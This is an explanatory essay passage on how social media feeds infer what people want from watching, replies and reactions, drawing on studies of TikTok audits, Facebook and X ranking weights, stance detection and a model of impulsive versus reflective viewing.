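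The distinction affects what would help. The trusted leak alert that should free Ben from watching might give an anxious checker one more thing to check. Showing that person more videos could be worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’*, which carries a 2025 Washington Post analysis, describes Kailey Stephen-Lane, a 30-year-old with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her therapist was helping her sit with her fears without fixating on them, while TikTok was "bombarding" her with videos about the symptoms that made her anxious. She said that clicking "not interested" no longer seemed to work, and she had to stop using the app for a while. She doesn't describe herself as checking for anything, so hers is only a related case, but it shows how a feed can make it harder for someone to pay less attention to a fear.

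### Inferring priorities from a doctor's tests

So far we have assumed Ben's priorities and worked out when he should check. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) do the reverse, inferring someone's priorities from their pattern of checking. Active sensing means choosing which observations to make, when to stop, and what to conclude. Their main example is a doctor who orders tests before making a diagnosis.

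The doctor tries to keep a total loss as low as possible. It has three parts, each with its own weight:

- accuracy, a penalty for a wrong diagnosis;
- deadline, a penalty if the patient develops a complication before the doctor has decided;
- cost, the price of each test multiplied by how much the doctor minds paying it.

The accuracy and deadline weights can vary by disease, and the cost weights can vary by test. For instance, a doctor might care far more about missing a lethal disease than a mild one.

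The model doctor starts from how common each disease is and revises the probabilities after every result. The doctor also revises them as time passes, because if a disease usually causes complications early, each hour without one makes that disease less likely. For every available test, the doctor compares the expected loss after taking it with the expected loss from making a diagnosis now. The test's value is the expected drop in risk, as it was for Ben, except that a result that arrives after the deadline has no value. The most informative test isn't always the best one, because informative tests are often invasive and may cause complications themselves. When no test is worth its cost and danger, the doctor stops testing and makes a diagnosis.

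To recover the weights, Jarrett and van der Schaar assume that the doctor is noisily rational, usually taking the step with the lowest expected loss. For any candidate set of weights, the algorithm calculates how likely the doctor would have been to take each recorded step, and multiplies these probabilities across all the patients. It then moves randomly through the possible weights, spending more time on those that make the record likely. This produces a range of plausible weights instead of a single answer, which is sensible because several sets will usually fit.

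Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated doctors. One doctor used a single test to decide whether patients had a second illness that would complicate surgery. Missing the illness had a weight of 0.75 and a false alarm had a weight of 0.25, so the doctor would assume the illness was present once its probability passed 25 percent. From 300 simulated cases, the method recovered weights close to the true ones. In another simulation, a hospital secretly favored one of two tests for the same disease. The method detected this bias in 300 of the hospital's cases and found none in 1,000 cases from the other hospitals.

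A third simulated doctor looked only one step ahead and required less certainty before diagnosing one of two diseases. Jarrett and van der Schaar deliberately analyzed this doctor as if each choice had been optimal, and their method translated the lower threshold into a higher accuracy weight for that disease. They describe such weights as what a person in effect prioritizes, and do not claim that the person consciously weighs anything. That is a fair description, but it means the method will also produce weights for someone who orders tests out of habit or because hospital rules require them.

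No real doctors took part in these experiments, and in the first two the simulated doctors decided as the model assumes. The method also requires the observer to know how accurate each test is and how likely it is to cause a complication. To apply it to Ben, we would need to know how reliably each video would reveal a leak and to see whether he left.

Even then, the weights would measure how bad it is to be wrong about a disease, to diagnose it late or to pay for tests, not what he hoped for. A researcher who hopes to find a patient with a rare disease could have the same weights as a doctor who dreads finding one. As with Ben and the collector, adding a bonus to every outcome in which the patient has the disease wouldn't change which tests are ordered.

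### Whether threats attract attention

According to Lerman, negative information attracts people because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic. If worried people therefore seek out bad news, a platform might recognize worry by the tone of what someone reads. The best-known evidence for this comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, which tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, with more than 205 million headline views. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. Since people clicked on only 1.39 percent of the headlines they saw, one negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 views.

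Because the story was the same in each experiment, the wording must have caused the difference. But negative words aren't necessarily threatening; the most common ones were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with sadness raised clicks, while words associated with fear lowered them by 0.7 percent for each standard deviation, though they had predicted that fear would raise clicks. They suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public and clicking is private.

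Another possible explanation is the value of information. The headline "Chlorine leak on Mill Road, stay indoors" frightens readers but also tells them most of what they need to know, so they have less reason to click. As far as the published analysis shows, nobody has tested this on the Upworthy headlines, and Robertson and colleagues make no claims about what readers felt.

Later analyses support part of the original result. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two language models judge the meaning of the headlines instead of counting words. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) examined 43,932 Upworthy headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*. Negativity about groups that readers didn't belong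 to raised clicks by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for negativity about their own groups. If people clicked mainly to learn about dangers to themselves, we might expect bad news about their own group to draw more clicks than it did. Some readers may see the other group as the danger, but hostility toward that group would explain the figures at least as well.

Upworthy may also be unusual. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on more than 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative language, which helped on some platforms and hurt on others. In five further experiments with 8,369 people, the effect depended on readers' goals. Readers who wanted credible news suspected that negative headlines were manipulative and engaged less, but negativity could add to the appeal for readers who wanted enjoyment. Someone checking on a danger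 presumably wants credible news, so a worried reader may be among the least likely to click on an alarming headline.

Findings on what people select are also mixed. In *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, Andersen and Shehata (2025) offered people news stories about Swedish schools. Participants preferred the positive stories overall, but those who already thought badly of the schools were more likely to choose negative ones. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences in how strongly individuals favored negative news.

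Attention and approval can also diverge. Kohout, Kruikemeier and Bakker tracked people's eyes as they looked at comments on social media (*May I have your Attention, please*). Negative comments held more attention than positive ones, according to Ellwood (2022, *Eye-tracking study suggests that negative comments on social media are more attention-grabbing*). Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*) analyzed six million Facebook posts by news organizations in six countries and found that negative posts received about 15 percent fewer reactions and 13 percent fewer comments than other posts. These results are compatible, since people can read bad news closely and still be reluctant to react or comment. Ben's interest would appear in eye-tracking data but not in counts of reactions and comments.

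How long people stay engaged also matters. In an experiment with a realistic social media feed, *The Paradox of Negative News* found that people were at first more likely to engage with negative news, but this difference faded after a few seconds, while interest in positive news held up better. The study aimed partly to explain why negativity attracts readers but also drives people to avoid the news altogether. A frightened person may read the news or avoid it, and if they avoid it, there is no record of their fear.

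The tone of what Ben watches is therefore weak evidence of worry. If he is watching to decide whether to leave, a report that the tanks passed inspection is as useful to him as a report that they failed. He should care whether a video is recent and about his own plant, and he has no use for a video of a disaster on another continent unless it reveals something about the tanks next door. A platform would learn more from how closely the videos relate to his situation than from how gloomy they are.

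### What a feed does with lingering

People mostly watch TikTok videos without saying what they want, so the company has to infer it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used automated accounts to investigate how. According to 9to5Mac, the reporters gave each bot an age, a location and a set of interests, but never entered the interests into the app. Each bot paused on videos with hashtags or images that matched its interests, and rewatched some of them.

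The reporters gave one bot, kentucky_96, an interest in sadness and depression. At its fifteenth video, less than three minutes in, it twice watched a 35-second clip about losing people. The next sad video came 23 videos later. After about 80 videos, TikTok was showing it more videos about relationships, and the bot swiped past advice on getting over an ex but lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. From its 224th video on, after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 percent of the videos it received were about sadness or depression.

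TikTok replied that the bots didn't behave like real users. That is a reasonable objection to the 93 percent figure, since few people respond to one subject so consistently, but the feeds of bots programmed with more varied interests also narrowed quickly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later and more systematic audit, used bots programmed to favor gaming, food or both. Their feeds usually shifted toward these subjects within the first 200 videos, and matching videos made up 52 to 67 percent of all the videos they saw. But these bots also liked the videos and followed the people who made them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of watching.

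Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating it in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing and replayed it from new accounts to create several accounts with the same history. They could then make each account behave differently and compare the results. The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting.

Each original account searched for its subject and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest. Sports betting made up 44.5 percent of the feed, compared with 1.5 percent for an account that skipped everything. Cooking also made up 44.5 percent, though it was more common to begin with, at 8.5 percent.

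To see how an account could undo this, Kaplan and colleagues copied a cooking account and let the copies go through 200 more videos each. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16 percent for copies that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for copies that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested". The last figure is about the level of an account with no history, so the button evidently outweighed the watching. In the main experiment, some accounts later went back to watching their old subject. The subject returned in 11 of 15 cases where the account had skipped it before, and in 5 of 15 where it had used the button. If Ben trained himself to scroll past the plant and then watched again one night because he smelled something odd, his feed might well fill up with it again.

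The Washington Post studied people instead of bots, using viewing histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users that contained 14.8 million videos. For each video on a subject, the Post counted how many of the previous 50 videos and the next 50 were on that subject. It then compared the results for videos that users watched at least 90 percent of with those for videos they skipped. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that users had to skip 1.3 videos, on average, to undo the effect of watching one about cats or politics, but 2.2 for one about mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its recommendations work.

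The comparison doesn't rule out other causes. Someone who watches a video about depression to the end may also search for the subject that evening, and the search could account for some of what follows. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a related project, suggested that mental health might be sticky because it is a subject "that a user only wants to engage with sometimes". Similarly, Ben's interest in the plant rises when he smells something and falls when he learns that all is well.

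Amy Russell, one of the Post's users, spent two years learning about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on TikTok, then saw a doctor and received a diagnosis that she says changed her life for the better. The videos had helped her decide whether to seek an assessment, so they were much less useful once she had one. But about one in eleven videos in her feed was still about mental health, and skipping them didn't seem to help. A system that had recorded only her interest in ADHD had no basis for predicting that a doctor's appointment would end it.

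The bots had no such reasons for watching. kentucky_96 wasn't sad but followed a rule about hashtags and images, although the Wall Street Journal concluded that TikTok "learns your most hidden interests and emotions". A widower, a student writing an essay on depression and a mother worried about her son could all have produced the same record, and a feed with 93 percent sad videos would be wrong for at least two of them. The audits show that the feed responds to lingering. Because the bots had no motives, the audits can't show whether the feed reflects a viewer's motives correctly.

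Researchers could still use bots to test whether a platform uses evidence that distinguishes motives. Suppose two bots watch the same number of videos about the plant each week. One watches them whenever they appear. The other stops for the day once it finds a recent video showing that nothing has happened, and watches more only when there is news. If their feeds turned out the same, we would know that the platform ignores when people stop watching, which is one of the few outward signs that they were looking for a warning.

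## Reactions, replies and shares that express disapproval

Ben never responds to what he watches, so a platform can only guess at his motive from when he looks and when he stops. Chloe starts responding a week after the ten videos. She posts corrections under them, presses the angry reaction on the worst one, and shares another with a comment on what it gets wrong. Her comments make it clear that she objects, but ranking software has usually counted replies the same way regardless of what they say.

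### How a ranking score adds up

TikTok and X, as mentioned earlier, rank posts by how likely a person is to respond to them. On X, the software multiplies the probability of each response, such as a like, a reply or a share, by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

This is the formula in xAI's *x algorithm*, the published code behind the feed. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The probabilities come from records of past behavior, but the company chooses the weights, which set how much each response counts.

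Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, an angry reaction at 5 and a reply at 10 (these numbers are made up). It has two posts it could show Chloe, a video that repeats a false emissions figure and a link to the plant's latest inspection report.

| Response | Weight | Probability for the false video | Points | Probability for the inspection report | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
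| Angry reaction | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 4.01 | | 0.45 |

The false video scores about nine times as high as the document Chloe needs. The predictions may be accurate, since she does answer false claims and reads inspection reports without replying. The mistake is in the positive weights, which count her objection as a request for more. Each correction she posts also becomes further evidence that she will reply the next time.

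No single weight on replies can suit both Chloe and Dev, because they use replies to express opposite opinions. Dev always compliments the guide under a good tour, so a negative weight would bury the videos he likes best. A weight of zero would ignore replies from both.

A company might still have good reasons to reward replies, such as wanting conversation on its site or thinking that a false claim does less harm with Chloe's correction under it. But then it is ranking posts partly by what it wants from her, and the score no longer measures what she wants to see.

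### Facebook's five-point reactions

Facebook gave users five ways to respond to a post besides the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, its ranking algorithm treated each of these reactions as five times as valuable as a like, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). The theory was that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. Facebook had said publicly only that reactions would count "a little more" than likes, according to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*.

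The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that a Facebook employee soon warned that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The formula was therefore giving such posts extra points, though this doesn't prove that the weight caused people to write them.

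Techdirt describes how Facebook reduced the influence of angry reactions. In 2018 it cut the weight of each one to that of four likes. By 2019 it could demote posts that received a disproportionate share of angry reactions. By the end of 2020 it had changed all the weights, so that "haha" and "wow" each counted as one and a half likes, "love" and "sad" as two, and "angry" as zero.

Critics of the press coverage objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry" all along. Techdirt's writer at first missed this when reading the Washington Post's article, and complained that other readers would think Facebook had deliberately favored anger. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", the least used reaction, so "love" contributed 125 to 150 points for every 5 from "angry". Cato also defended giving reactions in general a high weight, arguing that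 a response people choose less often is a stronger sign of interest than a routine like.

Facebook's ranking formula compares posts with each other, and under the 2017 weights, 100 angry reactions raised a post's score as much as 100 loves and five times as much as 100 likes. The complaint that matters for Chloe is that giving love and anger the same weight makes an objection count as a request. This is separate from whether Facebook singled out anger. The critics are right that it didn't, and usage figures suggest that the reactions lifted far more posts about weddings than about quarrels.

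Anger is also hard to interpret. Some people at Facebook argued that it was a core human emotion and could help people protest against corrupt governments. If a video claims that the plant covered up a leak, Ben might press "angry" because he is furious with the company, even though he is grateful to whoever made the video. Chloe might press it because she thinks the video is false. Giving the reaction a weight of zero keeps Chloe's anger from counting as approval, but it also discards evidence that Ben wants such news.

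Removing one reaction also changes little if replies still count for a lot. In the example above, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the false video's score from 4.01 to 3.01 and the inspection report's from 0.45 to 0.40, so the video still scores more than seven times as high. According to Techdirt, a reply on Facebook could be worth up to 30 likes. Around 2018 the company also shifted its ranking toward what it called meaningful social interactions, a change The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes as one of its biggest to the algorithm. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades. That is surely true, but a ranking formula can count disapproval as endorsement even if it didn't cause the disagreement.

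### What Twitter's ranking added in 2023

The Facebook documents show the weights, but we also need to know what people saw as a result and whether they wanted to see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, while covering the page so that nobody saw them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

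Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said which emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile toward the opposing side and how the tweet changed their view of each side. Because the comparison used accounts people had chosen to follow, it could show what the algorithm added to those choices.

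The table gives the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones. The unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings of the recent tweets typically varied.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
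| Author's hostility toward the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets were much angrier, especially the political ones, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents. People liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, which by the usual standard of revealed preference means they preferred its feed.

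Disapproving replies could explain part of this gap, since people may answer an infuriating tweet they would rather not have seen. But we can't tell how large a part from the audit, because it compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm. In April 2023 the algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Participants also didn't explain why they had responded to earlier tweets. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, which studied tweets from January and February 2023, found that how much Twitter promoted a tweet depended more on its rates of likes and replies than on its retweets and quotes. This is consistent with the idea that replies mattered, though tweets that attract replies differ from other tweets in many ways.

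Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed for each person. They scored each of the person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, then kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's.

The feed based on readers' stated preferences may also have been more one-sided. Nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So people who ask for less hostility may mean only hostility toward their own side. Breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility greatly reduced the attacks without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. But the researchers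 had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm. With a larger supply, people might have accepted civil tweets from their opponents.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The researchers also checked the ratings using labels from a language model and got broadly the same results. The findings are good evidence about one version of Twitter's feed over two weeks in 2023, but they may not apply to X's present feed, because the company has since replaced much of the system.

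### What X has disclosed since

When Twitter published some of its code in the spring of 2023, the accompanying notes gave replies a very large weight. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes an early reading in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to 75. An argument between Chloe and a video's maker would have fallen into the last category. These figures soon went out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that the company had already updated the file once and that platforms change their weights frequently.

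The code that X released in January 2026 listed the responses its new model predicts, but researchers told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that it lacked the transparency they would need to understand the feed. On August 13, 2026, X added the working weights. Antipov (*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026) reports that a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a quote (a repost with a comment) 5, and copying a post's link 20. Pressing "not interested" (−43.2), muting the author (−58.8) and reporting the post (−234) count against a post.

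The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, rather than the number of people who have done it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. X added a note explaining this the day after some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

With these weights and the same made-up probabilities as before, Chloe's false video would score about 1.5 and the inspection report 0.2. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight on replies rises from 5 to 20 for original posts if the author and the viewer follow each other. Critics sometimes follow the people they criticize, and if the follow is mutual, the video would score about 6. Most of the ways Chloe might object in public, such as quoting the video with a correction, would therefore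 still raise its score, and so would copying the link to send to a fellow fact-checker. None of the predictions that Antipov and JOPR describe distinguishes a reply that agrees from one that objects.

The negative weights could in principle correct this ranking. If the model predicted even a 3 percent chance that Chloe would press "not interested", the false video would lose 1.3 points and fall to about the level of the inspection report. That would work well for someone who argues with posts they wish they hadn't seen. But Chloe is collecting false claims and has no reason to press the button, so the model would have little basis for predicting that she would.

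These weights may not last either. On October 20, 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two changes that Musk had announced to make recommendations depend less on likes, reposts and replies. More recent studies suggest that the feed still has political effects. Nature Asia (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users in which turning on X's algorithmic feed may have made users' political opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. In August 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported another study. Ragebait is material designed to provoke anger, so we would expect it to benefit when objections count as approval.

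### Opening a post and approving of it

If a platform can't rely on replies, it might do better with other responses. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, compared several of them on an imitation social network they built. Each participant had two minutes to browse a feed of real political posts, half from the left and half from the right, in random order. The feed cut off every post after about 100 characters. Participants could click "Read more" to see the rest, and they could like or share posts. The study uses "attention" for a click on "Read more" and "engagement" only for likes and shares, so both terms are narrower there than in the rest of this discussion.

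The researchers ran the experiment once in Britain and three times in the United States, and asked participants to place themselves on a left-right scale. For each kind of click, they estimated how strongly people favored posts from their own side. Compared with someone equally likely to act on left-wing and right-wing posts, a person whose views are one standard deviation further to the right would have only about 8 percent higher odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one, but about 90 percent higher odds of liking or sharing it.

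The size of the gap varied. In Britain, the odds were 76 percent higher for likes and 82 percent higher for shares. In an American sample chosen to match the population's age, sex and party, they were more than three times as high for both. But in all four studies, political leaning predicted likes and shares more strongly than it predicted "Read more" clicks. The result held when the researchers simulated errors in the political labels, even when they assumed about 40 percent were wrong.

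This suggests that a like is fairly good evidence of agreement, whereas opening a post is very weak evidence. A platform that guessed people's politics from what they opened would often be wrong, because people also open posts by their political opponents. They may do so out of curiosity, worry about what the other side is planning, or a wish to argue.

Timing may also explain the gap, because people click "Read more" before they know everything a post says and often like it afterward. Participants had two minutes for 100 or 120 posts, or about a second each, so some may not have noticed which side a post was on until they opened it. To reduce this problem, the researchers labeled each post by its visible opening alone, but they concede that participants may have read less carefully than the researchers did. On a real platform, a familiar name or photograph often reveals an author's politics,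 so people might avoid opening their opponents' posts more than participants did here.

The experiment has other limits. The feed contained only political content, and the participants came from online panels. Two of the American analyses included only 382 and 236 people. The results didn't support the researchers' prediction that political leaning would make no difference to what people opened, although the difference was small. Most importantly, participants couldn't reply, so the experiment provides evidence about the responses people usually use to show agreement but no direct evidence about replies, which Chloe uses to object.

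Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Attention via Dwell Time and Engagement in a Social Media Browsing Environment*, found a similar split using the time people spent looking. In their experiment, 628 Americans scrolled through 120 posts, mostly news, and could say they would like or share any of them. The researchers gave each post one score for how credible it was and another for how sensational, based on other people's ratings of qualities such as how true, informative, provocative and surprising it seemed. They subtracted the time each participant needed to press a button, so that a like wouldn't inflate the looking time.

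People looked about 4 percent longer at a post that was one standard deviation more sensational, but their odds of liking or sharing it were about 20 percent lower. For a more credible post, they looked about 2 percent less and their odds of liking or sharing it were about 24 percent higher. The differences in looking time are tiny, and the likes and shares were hypothetical, so participants may have wanted to seem responsible. People were also more likely to respond to a sensational post the longer they looked at it. Epstein and colleagues point out that a feed that ranks posts by likes and shares could therefore still promote some sensational ones.

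Together, the two experiments support giving likes more weight than opening or looking, if the aim is to find out what people approve of. X, however, gives replies ten times as much weight as likes. According to comments in X's code, rarer responses need larger weights to register, which partly justifies the difference. But rarity can justify only the size of a weight, and whether the weight should be positive depends on what people mean when they reply.

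### Whether software can recognize an objection

Stance detection is the task of labeling whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral toward something. If software could do this reliably, a platform could predict supportive and objecting replies separately, instead of predicting replies in general. Suppose supportive replies kept their weight of 10 in Chloe's example, while objecting replies and angry reactions had a weight of zero. If every reply to the inspection report were supportive, the report would score 0.40 and the false video 0.01, which would reverse their order without any change in Chloe's behavior.

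Language models can already make related judgments. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4 answered the same questions as the human readers about an author's emotions, political leaning and hostility, and Milli and colleagues reached similar conclusions using its labels. Barrie and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, place posts on a scale from very left to very right, then kept only posts on which a majority of the model and the human judges agreed. This was sensible for an experiment, but it removed the posts that were hardest to classify, and a platform has to classify those too. Both studies looked at what a post expressed on its own and did not test whether a model can tell if a reply supports or attacks the post above it, so neither gives an error rate for rebuttals.

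Replies are harder to interpret, partly because a stance is for or against something in particular. If Chloe writes "The permit allows 40 tons, not 400", she opposes the video's claim, but her reply is favorable to the plant. Software that recorded only that she was "against" might stop showing her anything about the plant, including the permit.

Irony is harder to detect. Under a video by someone who has clearly never visited the site, Chloe writes, "Wonderful, another expert on valves." Every word is friendly or neutral, so a reader has to know that the speaker has made a mistake about valves, or that Chloe has corrected him before, to see that she is mocking the video. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4 had only the text of each tweet, without its images, videos or linked pages. Today's models are much more capable and can use all of these if they have access to them. Even then, a reply that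 says only "Sure" may be impossible to interpret without knowing about a private joke or a quarrel on another site.

A high accuracy figure could also be misleading. Suppose a model correctly labels 90 percent of supportive replies and 90 percent of objections, and a popular tour of the plant gets 900 supportive replies and 100 objections. The model will correctly flag 90 objections but wrongly flag 90 supportive replies, so half of its flags will be wrong. Under a video that gets 500 replies of each kind, only one flag in ten will be wrong. To judge a published accuracy figure, we therefore need to know how common objections were in the test and how common they are where the platform plans to use the model.

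Looking at many replies from the same person helps if the model's errors are random. In that case, a model that reads each reply correctly 90 percent of the time will almost certainly be right about most of twenty replies. But irony is a habit, so if Chloe is always sarcastic, the model may misread all twenty, and the platform will become more confident that she is a fan. The platform could reduce this risk by giving the model the whole exchange and by recording uncertainty instead of forcing each reply into one category.

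Even with a perfect stance detector, the platform would still have to decide what to show next. One person who objects to a false video never wants to see another, while Chloe is glad to find a claim she hasn't yet answered. Her past behavior might show this better than the wording of any single reply. She corrects each claim once, links to a source and ignores repetitions, so we would expect her to reply only to new claims. Someone who replies in anger is likely to answer the same claim every time it appears.

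## Impulsive use that people would not choose on reflection

Someone who angrily answers the same false claim every evening may regret it the next morning. People also regret time spent on things they like. Suppose Dev promised himself an early night after five videos about the plant, but watched ten. He enjoys the videos and approves of the plant, but on reflection he would rather have gone to bed after the fifth. Because the platform logged ten finished videos, it offers him another.

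In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that assumes people want whatever they consume to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. In the second case, refilling the bowl is a mistake, even if the host means well. In their model, the platform's only goal is to benefit its users, so any harm comes from its assumption about what they want.

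### Two selves and one feed

The model splits a viewer into an impulsive self, which reacts to the video that has just played, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Four numbers describe a session:

- *p* is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive self. When one does, the viewer goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".
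- *q* is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still gaining.
- *W* is the outside option, meaning what the reflective self would get from spending the same time elsewhere. For Dev, this is sleep.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each of them is worth *v* − *W*. The reflective self would now like to leave, but it gets the chance only when a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Until then the viewer watches *p*/(1 − *p*) further videos on average, gains nothing from them, and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

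average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. It knows its own weakness and stays away if the average benefit of using the app would be negative, like the agent in an earlier example that took the long way around to avoid a donut store.

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, a feed with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0 has sessions that last ten videos on average, and the viewer gains 10. A feed with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.8 has sessions that last nine videos on average. The viewer wanted five of them and couldn't resist the other four, so the gain is 5 − 4 = 1. A platform that measures only session length would rate the two feeds almost equally.

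Now suppose the platform keeps *q* at 0.8 and experiments with more and more tempting videos.

| *p* | Average length of a session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the viewer never opens the app) | 0 |

Each change looks like an improvement until the viewer quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only *p* changes, sessions are longest exactly where the benefit reaches zero. They think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

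A platform shouldn't necessarily avoid everything that appeals to impulse, because livelier editing might make videos both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile. If *v* rises with temptation, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions average nearly 14 videos. Dev's sessions get longer throughout, even though further increases in *p* hurt him once it passes 0.5.

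### Two ways for engagement to mislead

A platform can usually choose among many kinds of content, each with its own *p*, *q* and *v*. The main theorem compares the kind that produces the longest sessions with the kind that benefits viewers most. If they differ, the most engaging kind either has a higher *p*, so it is harder to stop watching, or has a higher *q* and a lower *v*, so it takes longer and gives less per item.

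If the more engaging content is no harder to stop watching, its longer sessions must come from a higher *q*, which means that viewers keep benefiting for longer. That would make them better off if each video were worth as much as before, so they can be worse off only if each video is worth less.

Ana could lose out this way without any lapse of self-control. One thorough explanation of the cooling system might be worth 9 to her, or 8 after subtracting the value of her time. A series that spreads the same material over ten videos might be worth 1.5 per video, or 15 in total, but only 5 after subtracting the value of her time. She would want to see each video and might regret none of them. The platform would still choose the series, because it keeps her watching ten times as long.

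Kleinberg and colleagues also describe when engagement is a good guide. If no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable per item, maximizing engagement gives viewers nearly the greatest possible benefit. They call such content "salad", as opposed to "junk food". Some platforms may well offer mostly salad, but they can't determine this from session length.

### Evidence from regrets, breaks and empty seats

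The platform could help by asking people how long they had meant to stay. If viewers meant to watch five videos and watched nine, the four extra imply that *p*/(1 − *p*) = 4, so *p* is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this kind of regret, since people who never open the app have none. The platform could also survey people's satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

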